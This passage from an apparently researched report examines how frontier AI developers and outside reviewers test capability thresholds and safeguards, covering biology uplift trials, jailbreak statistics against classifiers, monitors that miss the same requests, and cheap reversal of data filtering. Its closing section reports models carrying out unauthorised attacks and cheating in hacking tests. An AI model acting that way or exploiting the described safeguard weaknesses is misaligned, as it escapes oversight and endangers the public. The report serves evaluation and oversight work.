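A more concrete failure affected Anthropic's evidence on biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025, when it first released models protected by them, and April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, and it later downgraded that report's verdict on known weapons.

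Stress tests would not have found this gap, because a classifier that performs well in tests still can't block traffic that never passes through it. In safety-case terms, Anthropic assumed that the protection covered every route to the model. It could have checked this by comparing its records of exchanges with its records of classifier runs, but writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. Anthropic eventually found the gap and disclosed it, as its promise to report changes in its mitigations requires.

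Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, but no higher than low. The rating for automated research stayed at low, but Anthropic is less confident in it because its models now do too well on its best task-based tests for those tests to measure improvement. The report has no chapter on cyberattacks. Anthropic may not consider them catastrophic enough by themselves, but an overall judgement of low risk doesn't tell a reader how dangerous its models are in the hands of hackers.

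### What METR found

METR has reviewed these arguments since Anthropic began practising them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, but said some parts needed more analysis.

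METR was harsher about the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim could still be true. METR published the review in May, along with a second version that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. These expected changes suggest that the criticism had some effect.

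Under its policy, Anthropic has crossed the threshold for automated research if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and if AI's own contribution is plausibly a substantial cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

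In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

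A difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful. It mattered because the threshold turns a continuous quantity into a yes or a no, and the answer in the public version was a fairly confident no, although Anthropic's own staff were unsure.

The same day, METR published a broader study of the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

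Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier research. The benchmark scores alone are therefore not enough to establish whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two.

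METR had better evidence than the benchmarks, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, since a report on the danger of faster AI progress shouldn't add to that danger. But the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and the weaker part of the evidence for them.

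*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

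### What outside review can and cannot repair

This episode shows how much a developer controls even in an honest safety case. Anthropic chose the evidence, wrote the threshold and decided whether it had been crossed. It had also reworded the threshold since February, when the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Mowshowitz finds the new wording acceptable but argues that companies should need much stronger grounds to change a rule when a model is close to triggering it.

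The same decision determined whether Anthropic had to have its August report reviewed. Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the threshold, so the policy did not require a review. METR reviewed the report anyway and questioned that conclusion. Now that Anthropic says it has met the threshold, a heavily redacted report on such models should require a full outside review.

Reviewers can correct more when they can see more of the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Reviewers with that access can find a step that doesn't follow or a public sentence that is more confident than the private one, but they can't easily find a test result that the company left out. For the November study, METR examined data and interviewed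 staff, so it could choose some of the evidence itself. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected. Lorica notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR took no payment for the November study and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. These arrangements make it harder to hide a disagreement, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission for access. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has some reason to be less critical, though METR's record of criticism suggests that this incentive hasn't had much effect so far.

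An outside reviewer can't supply evidence that nobody has. In the invented misuse case, a reviewer could check the 50 hours by hiring a different team of attackers, but would have to guess what share of novices persist, just as the developer did. A reviewer also can't rule out covert capabilities with tests that a model with those capabilities could detect. But a reviewer can insist that the developer report a range instead of a single reassuring figure and work out whether the conclusion holds across the whole range.

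Reviews can also arrive too late to affect a decision. METR published its assessment of the July models 113 days after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Under the current policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, but its executives can approve the report without waiting for them. Anthropic is working towards having reviewers finish before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

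## Experiments on whether capability thresholds track real danger

Anthropic's risk reports, like most frameworks, rely heavily on tests of what models can do. A capability threshold lowers risk only if a model that crosses it makes a catastrophe easier to cause. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare test scores with what people can do.

### From exam questions to laboratory work

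Benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, provide the easiest evidence to collect. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. When models scored lower than experts, that was a good reason to think they weren't dangerous. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may be able to help someone build a weapon or may only be good at answering questions.

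Longer tasks are closer to real work. Testers give a model, or a person using one, hours or days to design a complete procedure, and graders look for mistakes that would ruin it. Nobody carries out the procedure, so the grade doesn't show whether the person could make it work.

The strongest evidence comes from controlled trials. Researchers randomly give some people a model and others only the internet, and the difference in their results is the uplift. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so they attempt a proxy, a harmless task that requires similar skills.

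Human uplift trials were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was too small to give statistically significant results.

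### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience with the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI.

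The AI group could choose among Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 models. It gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is weak evidence of how much help people could get from a product that has them.

Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. They worked alone, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

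Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three.

| Task | Difference with AI (percentage points) | Success rate with AI ÷ success rate without (95% confidence interval) | P-value |
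|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
| Measuring liquids | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing the virus | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. None of these differences is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

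The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for making several comparisons, so it was more likely that one would look significant by chance.

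Too few people finished the harder tasks for a comparison of the groups on each task to show much, so after the trial Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI probably helped people get further, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

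The main result doesn't rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval includes a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, which would mean twice as many successful attackers if it carried over to real attacks. The trial is good evidence against the much larger effects that some people had expected from benchmark scores.

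The participants' records suggest why AI helped so little. It gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA it often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image. More practice with AI might have improved their results, though those who used it most were not significantly better at growing cells.

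The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make these models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but it had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure beforehand and kept the judges from knowing who was in which group, so a funder would have had little room to influence the result.

### Why other studies found more uplift

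Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with AI and some without. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

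Both trials tested novices with models from the same period, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference. Participants at a computer could submit an answer the model had written, while those in the laboratory had to keep samples sterile and judge whether cells looked healthy. Even the participants at a computer didn't get all the help available, since models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

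Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety, reports a larger effect among experts. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure unworkable. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than a control group of six who had only the internet. Ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6.

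This trial differed from the one by Hong and colleagues in several ways. Its participants knew enough biology to catch some of the model's mistakes, and they had to write a procedure but not carry it out. The model was almost a year newer than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also scored partial progress, whereas Hong and colleagues' main measure counted only people who finished. By a similar standard, Anthropic would have found no uplift either, because nobody produced a complete procedure and the best one written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. Hong and colleagues also saw signs of help when they counted intermediate steps, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

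Anthropic's groups were small enough for chance to affect the results. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, but that may not explain the whole difference.

### How Anthropic applies its biology thresholds

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The lower one covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds. A model crosses the higher one if it can significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources to produce weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

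Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold. Hong and colleagues included Opus 4 in their tests, and their results suggest that it gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. If so, Anthropic acted early, as a company should if it wants a safety margin. The downside is that the classifiers block some people's harmless questions.

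The evidence about Mythos Preview was mixed. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of a notable ability. On virology questions with images, it scored 57%, compared with 22% for experts. More than a dozen specialists rated its help from 0 to 4, and their median rating of 2 also reached the mark for known weapons. But in the trial with PhD biologists, the average was 4.3 critical failures, and reaching the mark required an average below 1.8. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, and applied the protections anyway. By September, Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had crossed that threshold.

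Anthropic can tolerate this uncertainty about known weapons because it uses the protections either way. A mistake about novel weapons could matter more, because Anthropic thinks models that can replace rare experts probably need much stronger security against theft.

For the higher threshold, Anthropic checked whether at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, gave Mythos Preview a 4, meaning its insights were comparable to those of a world-leading expert. None of them gave it that score. In another trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and the graders did not judge any of the plans to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

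Anthropic also had to interpret the wording of its own threshold to reach that conclusion. It acknowledged that on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already provide significant help, because they make researchers more productive. It asked instead whether the model offered something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the policy to match. That interpretation fits the danger better, but the literal wording would have put the model over the threshold, and outsiders couldn't have known beforehand which interpretation Anthropic would use.

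The decision became harder with later models. In June, Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 was below the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which comes close to the wording of the threshold. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. An outside review by MCNAIR found that this decision relied mainly on tests that people have to run.

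In November, Anthropic again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The April figures illustrate how a model could go from well short of the mark to past it in one release. The average number of critical failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Another improvement of that size would bring it to 2.0, just short of the mark, and a slightly larger one would pass it.

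Trials and expert reviews take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and used automated tests to check that the final version had similar abilities. This makes a sudden late gain in ability harder to catch, because models now score so highly on many automated tests that even a large gain might hardly change the result.

### Hacking and AI research

In cybersecurity, testers can often observe the dangerous ability directly instead of inferring it from a practice exercise. For example, a model may find an unknown flaw in real software and write a program that exploits it. OpenAI put Astra at its Critical level for this ability. Anthropic's models do similar work for defenders through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these models have helped to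 secure critically important software.

Discovering real flaws is strong evidence that a model has the ability to do so, but failing to discover any, like failing a test, is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The discoveries also don't show how much damage attackers would do, because defenders can use the same model to fix flaws first.

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were no longer informative by April, when Mythos Preview exceeded the top human marks on every automated task. On one task, it made a program run 399 times faster, while a 200-fold speedup represents about eight hours of human work.

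Anthropic instead looked at the pace of progress. Faster coding alone isn't enough to cross the threshold, because Anthropic expects that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In April, it found that progress was faster than the earlier trend but attributed the gain to causes other than AI. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold either.

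Anthropic declared the threshold met in November partly because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they could check a test result, and a company that wanted to delay declaring a threshold met could predict slower progress.

### Attackers, missing steps and newer models

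Volunteers in a trial are poor substitutes for skilled or patient attackers. Hong and colleagues' participants had eight weeks, worked alone and weren't allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could practise for years or recruit a biologist. Skilled people might also need only a little help, so a model that is of little use to novices could still be dangerous when they use it.

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), stresses that the trial directly addresses only whether novices can use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Studying expert teams would be much harder, because researchers would have to recruit the experts and decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before. Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists fill part of this gap, but they tested only written work, not laboratory work.

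The laboratory trial also left out much of what an attack would require. The organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. An attacker would have to obtain those resources, combine the tasks and turn the result into a usable weapon. The trial can't show whether AI helps with those steps. If it doesn't, and attackers usually fail at them, greater success in the laboratory would add little risk. But if AI does help with them, the total effect could be larger than the trial suggests.

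Trials also lag behind new models. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. The results are a baseline for mid-2025 and can't show how much Mythos 5.2 would help a novice.

METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. The laboratory trial provides only one point of comparison, in which models with mid-2025 scores gave novices little or no extra success. Researchers would have to repeat similar tasks with stronger models to find the score at which the help becomes dangerous. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year.

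The post also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. A company can tighten the protections on a model it hosts if a later trial finds a danger. It can't do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the evidence for those models has to come before release.

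## Tests of whether mitigations hold

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer's protections have to stop people from misusing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups the technical measures by how they work. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse, detect and block harmful exchanges, or restrict who can use it and what it can access. The most detailed public results are for the filters that block harmful exchanges.

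### Filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype of the company's filters withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power to run. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four safeguard designs at Anthropic. Testers were given eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in an area. A failure counted as high-risk if one method got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

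| Design | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | 95% range if attempts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 |

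Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version of the filters and found their one high-risk failure after 30 hours. Nobody found a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the filters flagged 0.05% of requests, and they needed 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation.

This is strong evidence that the filters make misuse laborious, but weaker evidence that the newest design is the most robust, because there were so few failures. If the production version were no better than the previous generation, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

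Government testers have had more success against safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the expert time it needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A company deciding whether its filters are good enough can learn more from that time than from the fact that someone eventually succeeded. Protection also varies across companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four models also found wide differences.

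### What a clean test can establish

Companies sometimes report that a safeguard never failed in testing. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a safeguard passes all *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* is the value at which the chance of passing them all falls to 5%. This is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%, since a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. To support a claim that a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, a company would need about 3,000 clean trials.

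For Anthropic's production filters, the rule gives an upper bound of only 1.5 successes per 100,000 attempts, because testers made 198,000 attempts without getting all eight answers. But those attempts weren't independent, since a tester may send hundreds of variations on one idea and learn from each refusal. If every 40 hours of work counts as a single trial, the test contains about 43 trials and the bound rises to 7%. A company needs to know how many determined people would get through, and the 7% figure is closer to that.

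Even the 7% applies only to attackers who resemble the testers, because the rule assumes that future trials come from the same source as past ones. Attackers break this assumption because once one of them finds a method that works, they can reuse it and share it. The failure rate can then jump from almost zero to almost 100% without any change in the filter.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that nobody in the company's bounty programme, in 569,000 attempts on their two-stage design, found a way to get fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound from the bounty programme would have been about one in 190,000, but it would not have covered those experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks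 against the best-defended systems. A filter's record against people working by hand may therefore be a poor guide to how long it will last.

Developers can partly allow for unknown future attacks by making the test harder than a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, for example by letting them send more requests. A safeguard that survives such a test has some safety margin, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing what attackers will try next.

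### Refusal training

The model's own training to refuse harmful requests is a second layer of protection behind the filters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says this training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse and that separate monitors are now standard for frontier models. A company that relies on both layers may not notice when one weakens.

SecureBio, an organisation that assesses the biological risks of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asked for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With the full production safeguards on, every request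 failed. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

A test of the complete product would have given a perfect score both before and after the update, missing the near-total loss of one layer. That loss matters if an attacker gets past the filters or if OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer. The Forum advises developers to test safeguards both separately and together, and this case supports that advice.

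Refusals can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most scores barely moved between early October and early November. However, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That was an improvement, but it also means that a launch-day score may not describe the product people are using a few months later.

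### Monitors that miss the same requests

A monitor adds protection only when it catches a request the model would otherwise answer. Most tests count every harmful request equally, so they also give a monitor credit for catching requests the model would have refused anyway.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gave 647 harmful requests to an open-weight model and to seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests. The monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered. Adding a second monitor hardly helped if the total number of false alarms stayed the same. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

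A company therefore shouldn't assume that its layers fail independently, but combining layers can still help. Cunningham and colleagues combined a filter that reads text with one that reads the model's internal activity, and the pair did substantially better than either alone. Anthropic had trained both for a narrow set of weapons topics, whereas Karne mostly used general-purpose monitors across many kinds of harm. Karne also trained one monitor further, which raised its catch rate from 24% to 89% on the requests that the model answered, so the weakness is at least partly fixable.

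These figures are all for single requests, so they don't measure the effect of watching accounts over time, having people review suspicious cases and banning users. The Frontier Model Forum thinks human review may be harder to exploit than automatic checks but says it is slow and difficult to scale.

### Restricted access

A company can also offer its riskiest tools only to people it has checked, or release a model in stages. Researchers cannot easily test directly whether such checks keep out would-be attackers, because they have no representative group of attackers to put through the application process. They have instead tested whether people need the restricted tool.

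AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of this kind, developed with SecureBio, in which an AI agent has to recreate a specialised biological model from published scientific papers. In SecureBio's assessment, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks and sometimes beat the published baselines.

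If agents can reliably rebuild a specialised tool, withholding it protects less than it seems to, at least where its developers have published their methods. But SecureBio used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI has not released. The general model's safeguards may therefore help protect the restricted tools, and would have to cover requests to rebuild them.

### Removing knowledge before release

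AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that users of an open-weight model can often remove its filters and easily undo its refusal training. The most promising alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering pretraining data could make a language model much worse at questions related to biological threats without harming its general abilities. The effect survived up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new material), far more than refusal training or attempts to erase knowledge afterwards can withstand. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse it for less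 than $100.

Maiwald and colleagues, who include AISI staff, ran a similar experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins. They trained models of increasing size with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering was therefore well targeted, although most of the loss was in one virus family and some others showed almost none. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, even on the largest model.

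Researchers may be able to raise that cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during training, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same ratio held for the protein models, the cost would rise from $80 to only about $1,600. Finding enough of the right data might be the greater obstacle.

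Moonshot, a Chinese developer that is not among the twelve companies METR counts as having frameworks, has tried removal on a much larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training and then measured how often the model could exploit real software flaws.

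| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot compared two versions of the same model, so the difference between them is good evidence of what the removal achieved. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the score would have risen 57 percentage points from K3, and the removal cancelled only about a sixth of that rise.

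UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks. Moonshot therefore released a model that was much better at exploiting flaws than K3, which could already carry out a simple attack, though the new model was less capable than it would otherwise have been. Moonshot's figures also describe the model before anyone fine-tunes it, so they don't show how quickly a user could restore the missing ability.

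### From a blocked request to an averted attack

Even a perfect count of blocked requests would not measure risk. Anthropic's filters flag about 5,000 of every 10 million requests. If, hypothetically, ten of those 10 million came from people planning an attack, nearly all the flagged requests would be false alarms, and the number of blocks would be almost the same whether the filters stopped all ten or none.

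Blocking an attacker's request also makes no difference if the attack would have failed anyway. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about 95% of novices with unfiltered AI failed to complete the core tasks. A filter matters for the few who would succeed with the model's help and fail without it. Filters may also prevent some attacks that never appear in the records, by deterring people who expect to be blocked or reported.

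Safeguards on one model reduce risk less if attackers can switch to another (substitution, the *s* in the risk formula). By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks. Anyone hindered by the cuts to K3.1 Pro could use that instead, so the removal probably did little to reduce what attackers could get for free. In biology, a blocked user might turn to a specialised model. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found safeguards of some kind on 95% of frontier language models but on only 1.4% of other biological AI models. Those models do narrower jobs and usually require more expertise, so they replace only part of what a chatbot offers a novice.

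Safeguards on closed models may still delay attackers. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. During those months, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent. The delay helps less against biological weapons, since developing a vaccine or improving disease surveillance usually takes longer than patching software.

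### Security of model weights

All these protections, apart from gaps in the model's knowledge, depend on the company keeping control of the weights. Public surveys of safeguards pay much less attention to weight security than to these protections. The Frontier Model Forum leaves organisational security out of its report on mitigations. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, reviews five practices, and weight security isn't among them. SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks and found that none proved its security sufficient.

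Companies may have good evidence that they keep private, since publishing the results of attempted break-ins could help a thief. But it would also be hard to show through testing that theft is very unlikely. A full attempt to steal a model takes a skilled team weeks or months, so a company might manage only a handful. If five attempts all failed, the 95% confidence limit on the chance of success would still be as high as 45%. (The 3/*n* rule is too rough for so few trials.) Even one successful theft would be a permanent failure, because a company can't retrieve a stolen copy the way it can patch a jailbreak.

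A company therefore has to rely more on the design of its security, such as limits on how fast anyone can copy data out of the building where the weights are stored. Outsiders could check some of that design without seeing the details that would help a thief.

### Measures against misaligned behaviour

Developers mainly guard against a model pursuing its own aims by training it not to. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members do this training, wrote in 2025 that the field "currently lacks reliable methods to assess alignment effectiveness". The Forum was partly concerned that a model might score well in training while learning a goal its developers didn't intend.

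Testers can put a model in a simulated situation and count how often it misbehaves. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. Two months earlier, AISI had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. These results show that current training doesn't reliably prevent such behaviour, but not how much worse the models would behave without it.

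Simulations can also miss a problem entirely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Long tasks gave the model more chances to take unwanted actions, so a short test would have underestimated the problem even if the model behaved the same way in testing and in use.

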